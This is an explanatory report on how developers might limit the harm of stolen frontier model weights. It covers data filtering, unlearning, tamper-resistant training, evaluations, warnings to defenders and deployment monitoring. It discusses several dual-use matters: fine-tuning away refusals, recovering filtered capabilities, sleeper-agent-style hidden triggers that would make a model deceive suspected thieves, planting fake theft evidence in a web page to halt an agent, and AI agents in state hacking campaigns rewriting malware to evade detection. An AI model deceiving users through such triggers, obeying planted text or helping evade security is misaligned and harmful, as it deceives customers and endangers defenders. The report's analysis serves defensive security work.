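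This looks hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The most likely explanation is that the tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts. It also used larger models and a different topic. A thief who wants working knowledge will therefore probably need much more than two novels' worth of text, but neither number is a reliable estimate of how much text it would take to restore a dangerous ability in a frontier model.

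The results also depend on what is filtered out. Filtering out a whole field of science has worked better than filtering out a niche topic, according to Casper and colleagues, and one attempt to apply filtering to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering does little against general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a tendency doesn't need precise facts that appear in only a few documents.

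Models that work with biological sequences may behave differently again. In earlier work, researchers fine-tuned Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, on the viral genomes its developers had left out of its training data. This improved some of its dual-use abilities (those with both harmless and harmful applications), but nobody knew how good the model would have been without the filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, which varied the size of the protein models and the amount of filtering, and measured the computing needed to recover the lost ability.

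### Taking the knowledge out afterwards

Filtering requires the developer to decide what to remove before training. If tests on the finished model reveal a dangerous ability, retraining could take months. Unlearning is meant to remove the ability from the finished model instead. In a common version, the developer trains the model so that its internal activity on a forbidden topic becomes random, while its activity on other topics stays the same.

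Unlearning can appear to remove more knowledge than filtering the training data, until someone fine-tunes the model. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing the stronger form of token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. The unlearned model's errors on medical text fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, which suggests that the knowledge was still there.

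*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) lists three things a developer would want from a method for removing a dangerous ability. It should work on a finished model once a test has revealed a problem, withstand both fine-tuning and the removal of refusals, and leave useful abilities intact. The researchers tested unlearning methods and methods that try to locate an ability inside the model, using fact recall and running code as harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. None of the methods met all three requirements.

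Developers can also simulate a thief's fine-tuning repeatedly during training and adjust the weights so that it makes little progress. People who propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. This is partly because developers train each defence against a narrow range of attacks, and it may fail against others. Defences that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency considerably.

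O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the models on false information. They used another model to rewrite biology documents with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and mixed these into the late stages of training. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. They suspect that even incorrect documents exposed the models to enough of the subject to improve their guesses.

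Glarou and Jaggi got further by combining filtering with something like unlearning throughout pretraining. They removed the most medical fifth of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical part of what they had removed, making the model worse at predicting it. The table gives their results for models of about a billion parameters. Loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct answer, and the increases are relative to a model trained on all the text.

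| Method | Increase in medical loss | Increase in biology loss | Tokens of medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering alone, and it damaged the model's performance in biology less than unlearning or token filtering did. In the smallest models tested, it took only three times as much, so the advantage seems to grow with model size. This would matter a great deal if it continued to frontier scale, but the largest model tested was perhaps a thousand times smaller than a frontier model.

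The protection was still weak in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about the length of fifteen to twenty novels, and only 0.01% of the model's training text. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack for about eight times as long, the suppressed model matched the token-filtered one on medical questions.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot has tried to remove hacking ability from a model near the frontier. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion parameters, in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by early November. Before publishing them, it removed hacking-related material from the training text and from the reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and is scored. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

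On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57 points, and the cuts reduced that gain by less than 10. They also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter more in a long attack where every step has to work.

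Hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than virology, because a model that is good at programming can read code, notice mistakes and use software tools, all of which a hacker needs. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the unsolved problems, asking whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defence. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 for longer, so leaving hacking material out of the new training wouldn't by itself remove what K3 had already learned.

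Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability beyond what was already available. K3.1 Pro met that standard with its score of 81%, since by Moonshot's count DeepSeek's rival open-weight model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Filtering would probably fall far short of making a stolen frontier model useless for cyber operations. The 81% is also a score for the model as Moonshot released it, before anyone tried to restore the missing skills.

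### Why a state is the hardest case

No change to the weights can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* describes the practical aim as making recovery as expensive as possible without destroying useful skills. But a cost that would stop a student, such as a few thousand dollars' worth of fine-tuning, wouldn't stop a state that had spent millions of dollars on stealing the model.

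The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 chip-hours on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. If the time rose in proportion to size, the same attack on a model with a trillion parameters would take about 5,000 chip-hours, or a day on roughly 200 chips. That attack didn't fully restore the missing knowledge, but even if a state needed a hundred times as much computing, a thousand chips could do it in three weeks. A state able to put a stolen frontier model to serious use would probably have that many.

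A state can also get the training material. Much of what developers filter out comes from public websites and journals, where anyone can collect it again. The rest is held by specialists and in non-public records, and a state with a weapons programme or a large hacking force has both. O'Brien and colleagues' best hope is that attackers will struggle to find good data. That hope is weakest against a state, which is the attacker most likely to steal the weights. A state could also skip the fine-tuning and give the model the relevant documents with each question.

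Developers can't filter out dangerous abilities that they need their models to have. A company that wants its model to find software flaws for defenders can't leave hacking skills out of the weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions an alternative to filtering that produces two models, one of which keeps the dual-use ability for trusted users. That could work well for controlling which customers get the ability, but a thief with access to both models would take the more capable one.

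O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter sensitive knowledge out of a model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions could consult. They propose this as a way to manage customers, but it might also survive a theft better, because a thief who got only the weights wouldn't get the knowledge. It suits facts better than skills, since a database can hold the results of virology papers but probably can't make a model good at hacking.

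Even perfect filtering would leave a state with most of what it wanted from a stolen model. Developers most want to keep a model's general abilities in programming, planning and AI research, and nobody proposes to filter those out.

### If the weights leak onward

Criminals and small groups, by contrast, may have the weights and a few rented chips, but no virologists, no private records and no easy way to tell whether the model's answers are right. A model that has never learned the dangerous material could be much less useful to them than one that has only been trained to refuse requests about it. Refusal training offers hardly any protection even against these groups, since someone with ordinary skill can remove it for a few hundred dollars.

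How much filtering helps depends on which copy leaks. If the state restores the missing knowledge for its own use and that version gets out, the people who receive it don't have to restore the knowledge themselves. The same is true if another capable group restores it and shares the result, as people already do with models whose refusals have been removed. Restoring knowledge is harder than removing refusals, so filtered models may stay limited for longer, but filtering would no longer limit anyone who could find one good restored copy.

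This makes the case for filtering stronger for biology than for hacking. The state gains little from biological weapons advice and has little reason to restore it, so a leaked copy might well still lack it. The state would want hacking skills, so it would have restored any that were missing, and it might then leak the improved version. A developer who fears onward leaks should therefore start by filtering material that is useful to amateurs but of little interest to the likely thief.

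Open-weight safety research covers more than keeping abilities out of models. Casper and colleagues sort their 16 problems into five areas: training data, tamper-resistant training, testing models under tampering, releasing models in stages, and tracing models after release. Staged release can't help if someone steals the whole model, but tracing might. Some researchers build a recognisable pattern into the weights, and others have developed statistical tests for whether two models come from the same training run. If a leaked copy appeared on a public site, these methods could help the developer recognise it, and perhaps learn of a theft it had missed. They wouldn't help if the state kept its copy private, and it is still hard to make a pattern that survives heavy modification.

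Legal terms offer even less protection. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models despite a licence prohibiting military use, and a thief hasn't agreed to any terms.

### Training a model not to work for a thief

A developer could also train the model to respond to being stolen. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights. Even then, Claude is not supposed to deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being shut down.

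A model trained not to work for a thief would first have to detect that it had been stolen. Its only evidence is the text and files it is given, and a state can write instructions that look like those of an ordinary business customer. Unfamiliar software, requests in the style of an intelligence agency, or a date long after the model should have gone into service might be clues, but a competent thief would hide most of them. If the model did detect the theft and stop helping, the thief would see the refusals and could train them away like any others. The developer can't protect this safeguard by leaving something out of the training data, because unwillingness to work for a thief is a tendency rather than a fact, in the distinction O'Brien and colleagues draw.

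A hidden response to a trigger would be harder to remove. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in their largest models. A developer could in principle use the same approach against thieves, with a trigger that appears only outside its own servers. A thief who didn't know the trigger might never find the behaviour, and the possibility that one exists could make a state hesitate before using the model for anything important.

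But the developer would then be running a model trained to deceive anyone it took for a thief. If the trigger went off by mistake, the model would deceive the developer's own customers, who would have as much trouble noticing as the thief. Safety researchers would also find it harder to tell deception the developer had trained in from deception that had arisen by accident. Anthropic's choice of open, passive refusal avoids these problems but is easy to defeat.

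The open version could still be useful against a careless thief or an amateur who receives a leaked copy and runs it unmodified. It has little downside if false alarms are rare. A customer might trigger one by accident, for instance by running the model on an isolated government network. An attacker could also trigger one deliberately by planting false evidence of a theft in a web page that a legitimate agent reads. This would be a simple way to stop the agent from working if the model treated the evidence as real.

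## What are evaluations worth once the model is gone?

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how well a model can do something harmful, such as break into a network or troubleshoot lab work with a virus. It doesn't change a thief's copy of the model, so its value depends on what people do with the result. Developers mostly use evaluations to decide whether to release a model, but they can also use them to decide how strongly to guard the weights. Developers or a government can also use the results to warn defenders about what an attacker may now be able to do. If the weights are stolen before release, the release decision doesn't restrict the thief and any extra security comes too late for that model, but the warning becomes more valuable.

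### Releasing, guarding and warning

In October 2026 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, began testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, three weeks before the model's release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the blocking classifiers turned off rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused all such requests. These refusals gave OpenAI a second barrier against customers who got past the classifiers. They would have made no difference to a state that had copied the weights in October, because the state would have had the earlier variant and could have removed the refusals from the later one anyway.

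Sometimes a developer holds the model back altogether. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that the company had pulled GPT-6.1. Holding a model back keeps it from ordinary criminals, but after an early theft it also prolongs the state's head start over the organisations it attacks. A developer that suspects a theft may therefore want to give defenders access quickly after an alarming test result, which is nearly the opposite of the usual response.

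OpenAI has also used test results to decide how to guard a model. On 7 August 2026 it announced that a few days of tests on Astra, then an upcoming model, meant it could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety rules. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI then began adding stronger encryption and protection for the weights, isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

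These controls came too late to protect any copy a state had already taken. They could still keep that state from taking later versions of Astra, or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

Warning defenders about what a model can do is more valuable after a theft than before. If a state has stolen the model, test results describe what that state could do to defenders today, rather than what they will probably face once the developer releases the model or rivals catch up. The developer can give this warning without knowing about the theft, by telling defenders what the model can do and the earliest date on which someone could have copied it.

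### Tests that come too late

Outside tests can fall close to release, as the dates for GPT-6.2 Astra show. SecureBio published its own timeline, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the dates of hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model |
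| 30 October | SecureBio sends OpenAI its first findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions that are candidates for launch |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests a pre-release version |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model and rates it Critical |
| 1 December | AISI publishes its results |

A version of the model had existed for at least 22 days when OpenAI released it, and at least 36 days when AISI's results came out. OpenAI's staff presumably had it even earlier.

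METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, criticised most companies' safety policies in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) for treating AI like a car that has to pass a crash test before it goes on sale. That approach works if the danger comes mainly from customers. But a powerful model can also do harm while it is still inside the company, because someone may steal it, staff may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals nobody intended. METR wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid building models they can't handle safely. At a minimum, they should test for dangerous abilities before staff use the model widely.

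METR also points out that training is harder to reverse than deployment. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can stop serving it to outsiders, but halting a dangerous model's training leaves the weights on the company's machines, where they could still be stolen.

For early theft, even METR's minimum may be too late, since the finished weights exist before anyone uses them. A developer would do better to test the copies it saves during training and tighten security when one gets close to a dangerous level. This is harder than testing a finished model. A half-trained model may follow instructions badly and so score lower than its knowledge would allow, and each round of testing takes time (SecureBio needed four days just for its first findings). To get a fair result, the developer would have to train each saved copy briefly before testing it, and allow for further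 improvement before the next test.

OpenAI now does part of its testing earlier. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. The evaluation tests whether the model is likely to misbehave when staff use it, not what a state could do with it, so a model could pass easily and still be an excellent hacking tool for whoever stole it.

Before training starts, a developer can rely only on forecasts, and recent forecasts have been too low. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI has repeatedly raised its expectations for AI hacking this year. AISI spent five months building its hardest test and expected it to last for some time, but two models passed it the first time it was used. A developer that bases its security on such forecasts should probably plan for a somewhat more capable model than it expects.

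### A model with no release date

Anthropic's Model 2 shows why tests shouldn't depend on a release. The company told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains and evaluates but doesn't intend to release. Staff still use it heavily for coding, generating data and longer tasks that it carries out by itself.

A rule requiring tests before release would never apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. An internal Anthropic model would not get a system card either, because the company publishes those at release. Outsiders know about Model 2 only because Anthropic's risk reports also cover internal models. According to its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects to publish a report every three to six months. A state that stole an internal model just after one report could therefore use it for up to six months before defenders read about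 the model.

Defenders might not learn much even then, because tests on which every recent model gets close to full marks can't show how much more a thief would get from Model 2 than from Mythos 5. The scores show only the minimum that a new model can do. The company would need to have harder tests ready before it trained the next model.

### Testing the model a state would run

Much of what developers publish about safety describes the model with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports, for example, that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, in which people try to get round the refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement makes the model harder for customers to misuse, but a state that stole the weights would fine-tune the refusals away, and neither percentage measures what its copy could do.

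*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported tests from only before or only after they added safeguards, and argued that they should report both. A test with safeguards on often can't show whether a model is unable to do something or refuses to do it. The developer may care about both results before a theft, but only the test without safeguards is much use for a warning about a stolen model.

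Even that may be too mild a test, because a state can give the model extra training, tools and advice from its own experts. OpenAI tried to measure how much this adds before it published its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to gather specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such an attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a model of this quality from scratch.

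They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without harming its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist datasets, some of them internal to OpenAI. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained it on competition puzzles in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

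The released version scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it did better than the human experts on those questions, so the released version's score alone would have badly understated the danger. But the retrained model still did worse than the experts at debugging protocols, even after training on that task.

The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It also did worse than o3 overall, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level beneath Critical. In external tests by SecureBio, the two models performed about equally. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in biology, chemistry or hacking.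 OpenAI then published the weights.

The design would work just as well for a model that a company means to keep private, but the reassuring result doesn't carry over. Gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's best models at the time, whereas a state that stole weights before release would probably take the strongest model it could find. The state could also spend much more than a few million dollars and have its own scientists and hackers work alongside the model. On the other hand, OpenAI used its own training methods, which are among the best in the world. Some states might not be able to match them, so the study may have overestimated what those states could get out of the weights.

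The study also left out AI research. Wallace and colleagues reasoned, sensibly, that gpt-oss wasn't close to High in that area and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this. For a stolen frontier model, the omission would be serious, because a state may use the model mainly for AI research.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 to find out how much it would add to what anyone could already download. All three come from Chinese companies. If the likely thief is China, a comparison of this kind also gives a rough idea of what the theft would add to the models it already has, though the researchers probably didn't intend that use. It would probably exaggerate the gain, because they didn't give the Chinese models the extra training they gave gpt-oss, and because a state may have better models than the ones its companies publish.

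### An AI break-in for $168

The most recent test of hacking ability comes closer to how a stolen frontier model might be used. AISI uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself. AISI planted a weak route for the model to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy, its newest and hardest, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

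AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every run they completed. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and no human helped them.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

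The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before. In April, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range with a planted route, and it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

Tests with safeguards off are the right ones for judging a theft, though AISI warns that they do not reflect how the models perform in public use. At the median cost, a thousand attacks on networks like this one would come to about $168,000 at OpenAI's prices, but a state with the weights would pay for its own chips and electricity instead. Human hackers good enough to do the same work are scarce, and even a state can't hire a thousand of them in a week.

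The test has two important gaps. The network had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access for long. This is a serious gap for judging what a spy agency would gain, because spies usually want to stay unnoticed. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break in from outside.

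The error matters less for a state than for an amateur, because a good hacking agency can often get its first foothold by other means and use the model for the rest. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

Real products have proved harder. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium, 39% of Hard and none of Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of the three lower levels. The newer model was much better at hacking than its predecessor, but Zero Energy doesn't show that it can break into anything it targets.

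### Do published results help thieves choose?

A public test score could show a state which model is worth stealing. METR accepts that openness sometimes conflicts with security, and that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives it some protection. The details of a worst-case test might also help a thief get more out of the weights. Wallace and colleagues considered this risk, described their methods only in outline, and did not release the retrained models.

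Publishing evaluations of the best-known models reveals little, because a foreign intelligence service doesn't need a test report to know that OpenAI's newest model is worth stealing. But evaluations of an internal model can reveal that it exists. When Anthropic disclosed Model 2, for example, it may have alerted a spy who had been planning to steal Mythos 5 to another target.

A state that already has the weights can run its own tests, so it gains little from reading someone else's results. After an early theft, the remaining danger of publishing results is that they attract other thieves or draw attention to the developer's next model. But the developer usually won't know whether a theft has happened, so it has to allow for both possibilities.

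METR suggests treating dangerous abilities like software flaws, which can be disclosed responsibly without being announced immediately. A developer could first tell government agencies and the makers of widely used software, then publish after it has tightened its security. In August OpenAI instead announced its concerns about Astra the day after concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities, while it was still putting the stricter controls in place. That gave defenders more time but also alerted thieves that a newly dangerous model was not yet fully protected. Private warnings avoid this, but they reach only the organisations chosen to receive them, which probably don't include hospitals or small suppliers.

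### How far to trust a low score

A high score is good evidence that a model can do something under the test's conditions, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it can't. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A state with its own copy could provide all of these, plus human hackers to help when the model got stuck. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", even for the models that succeeded.

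More effort doesn't always raise a model's score. Wallace and colleagues ran many copies of their retrained model on the same biology questions and took the most common answer, but scores didn't improve. For hacking, they briefly tried training on worked examples and adding supporting software, and neither helped much. A low score can therefore give defenders some reassurance if the testers tried hard and further effort had stopped raising it, but not much if they only ran the standard model a few times.

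Underestimating a stolen model is also worse than overestimating it. If a test overestimates the model, defenders fix some flaws earlier than they needed to. If it underestimates the model, they may leave a hospital or a power company open to a state that can already break in. Test results are therefore more useful for warning defenders than for reassuring them, and a developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability should warn defenders about it, as OpenAI did in August.

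### What to tell defenders

On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC warned organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI changes the risks they face. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours.

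That advice makes sense whether or not anyone has stolen a model. To decide what to protect first, though, defenders need more than the news that AI has become better at hacking. A warning based on an evaluation should contain:

- The task the model completed and the kind of system it attacked. A bank can't do much with a "Critical" rating, but it can act on the news that a model moves through a well-defended office network by itself.
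- The access it had at the start. If the model began inside the network, as in Zero Energy, separating internal systems from each other is at least as urgent as strengthening the outer defences.
- The time and money it needed. An attack that costs $168 threatens thousands of organisations that a state would never have assigned a human team to.
- What the testers removed or added, including refusals, extra training, tools and human help.
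- Where it failed and what nobody tested. For Zero Energy, this includes hiding from a security team.
- The earliest date on which a thief could have had the weights. Companies rarely give this date, and without it defenders will tend to count from the release, which may be months late.

A warning should also estimate when less capable attackers will have the same ability. The lag between open-weight models and the frontier is a rough guide. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking. A later comparison found smaller gaps, though AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not keep up with the big jump that began with Mythos Preview. A theft removes the delay for one state, and an onward leak could remove it for everyone else.

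Some evidence suggests that defenders act on warnings. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had since issued security fixes at record rates, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The warning may explain little of the increase in fixes, since software makers can also use AI to find their own flaws. The count of attacks also excludes unnoticed ones, which would include the most successful attacks by a state with a stolen model.

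## Whom does deployment monitoring still protect?

Deployment monitoring includes everything a developer does on its servers to detect and stop misuse of a model. It doesn't reach a copy that a state runs on its own chips. After an early theft, monitoring works only on people who still use the model through the developer, a large group that includes other states. Much of what the public knows about how state hackers use AI comes from developers monitoring their own customers.

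### The parts of the system

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives a good description of the safeguards the company built for Claude Opus 4 and has since extended.

Classifiers are language models that check each request and answer in real time and block the answer if it falls in a prohibited area. Anthropic specified which uses are prohibited, which are clearly harmless and which could be either, then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. The first version covered only biological weapons.

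Other monitors read the logs afterwards. They can spend more time on each conversation, so they judge it better, but by then the customer has the answer. Logs are most useful against slow projects, such as making a weapon. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says they also help against hacking campaigns, because requests that look harmless one at a time can add up to an attack. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

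Organisations with good reasons to do work that the classifiers would block can apply for an exemption. Anthropic checks that each applicant is genuine, has basic security and has followed the usage rules. It keeps monitoring exempt customers and can turn the classifiers back on.

Anthropic also has a threat intelligence team, which it says investigates real cases of misuse. The company bans the accounts involved and shares what it learns with authorities and other companies. Outside firms search forums and black markets for tricks that get past the safeguards. When one turns up, Anthropic can use a language model to write many variations on it and train a classifier to block them, which it aims to do within days or weeks.

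### Two products from one set of weights

Fable 5 "has the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5" plus extra safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Anthropic kept this arrangement for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights according to the September edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Fable 5's classifiers screen for four kinds of request: hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation, and work on building frontier AI. When one triggers in Anthropic's apps, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as writing code that exploits software flaws. The classifiers keep the public from using this extra capability,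 but a thief who copied the weights would have it.

Mythos 5 also has restrictions. Under the access plans Anthropic announced in June 2026, security partners would use the model without the hacking classifiers, and selected biologists would use it without the biology classifiers. Neither group would get both exemptions.

| Who runs the model | Hacking classifiers | Biology classifiers | Anthropic keeps logs |
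|---|---|---|---|
| The public (Fable 5) | On | On | Yes |
| Security partners (Mythos 5) | Off | On | Yes |
| Selected biologists | On | Off | Yes |
| A thief | None | None | No |

A thief would thus have a less restricted model than any of these customers. The thief might not need to remove the refusals trained into the weights, because it might find the "helpful-only" version that Anthropic also makes during training, which has no safeguards. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons.

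### What developers learn while states are customers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the Chinese state-linked campaign that used Claude Code. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. The attackers targeted roughly thirty organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points per campaign. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

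Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Monitoring let the company interrupt the campaign and warn some victims, but it didn't prevent every break-in.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a more elaborate Russian operation. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

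The Russian group's AI agents also checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic could see how the group made the malware and which organisations the group was planning to attack, whereas a victim would normally see only the finished malware, if anything.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions one of the smaller operations, in which two Chinese undergraduates' automated search for software flaws produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. One request, probably from a user in the Chinese military, contained surveillance footage of a person someone was tracking, which taught Anthropic something about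 Chinese surveillance.

These are Anthropic's own accounts of the cases it considered most notable, so they don't show how much misuse it catches. Anthropic can also see only what people do with Claude. It found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models beyond one case of distillation, which is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been public for fewer than three of the nine months the report covers, and Anthropic suspended access to it for part of that time.

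### What disappears when a state has its own copy

If the Russian group had run Claude on its own chips, Anthropic would have had no logs, and so no list of targets to warn. The organisations under attack would have had to find the intruders themselves, while the group kept rewriting its malware to avoid detection.

They would have had some help from Microsoft, which published a description of how the group attacked people through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026, about two months before Anthropic's report. Security companies can study attacks on the systems they hit, regardless of which model the attackers used or who was running it. But they can usually do this only after an attack has reached someone, whereas a developer can sometimes see one being prepared.

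The developer would also lose the ability to interrupt the thief's operations, because it could not cut off access to a stolen copy. When a developer bans hackers from its own service, they have to stop and find another way to work, which may give a victim time to change its passwords or remove an intruder.

Misuse by other customers would also become harder to stop, because Anthropic uses what it learns from each case to improve its safeguards. Capable state hackers are probably among the first to try new methods, and criminals copy them. Anthropic says the approach it saw in the 2025 Chinese campaign has since spread to every class of attacker it investigates. If the most inventive hackers leave the service, the developer may not see their methods until someone else uses them.

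In its July 2026 position on open-weight models, Anthropic argued that the most dangerous model may be one a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the military and the security ministry. A stolen model that a state kept to itself would pose much the same danger, and the state wouldn't have to train it.

Logs might still provide weak evidence of a theft. If investigators found traces of Claude's work on a victim's computer and Anthropic had no matching traffic in its logs, somebody might be running a copy elsewhere. The evidence would be stronger if the developer had never released the model, since very few people should be using it. Theft would still be hard to prove, because models from different companies often write similar code and logs aren't kept forever. If a known state group suddenly stopped using the service, that would be even weaker evidence, because the group could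 have switched to another company's model.

### Who still has to use the developer's servers

If China stole the model, Russia, Iran and North Korea would still have to use the developer's service, steal a copy themselves or settle for something else. The Russian campaign shows that even a state with experienced hackers may rely on a commercial service for much of its work.

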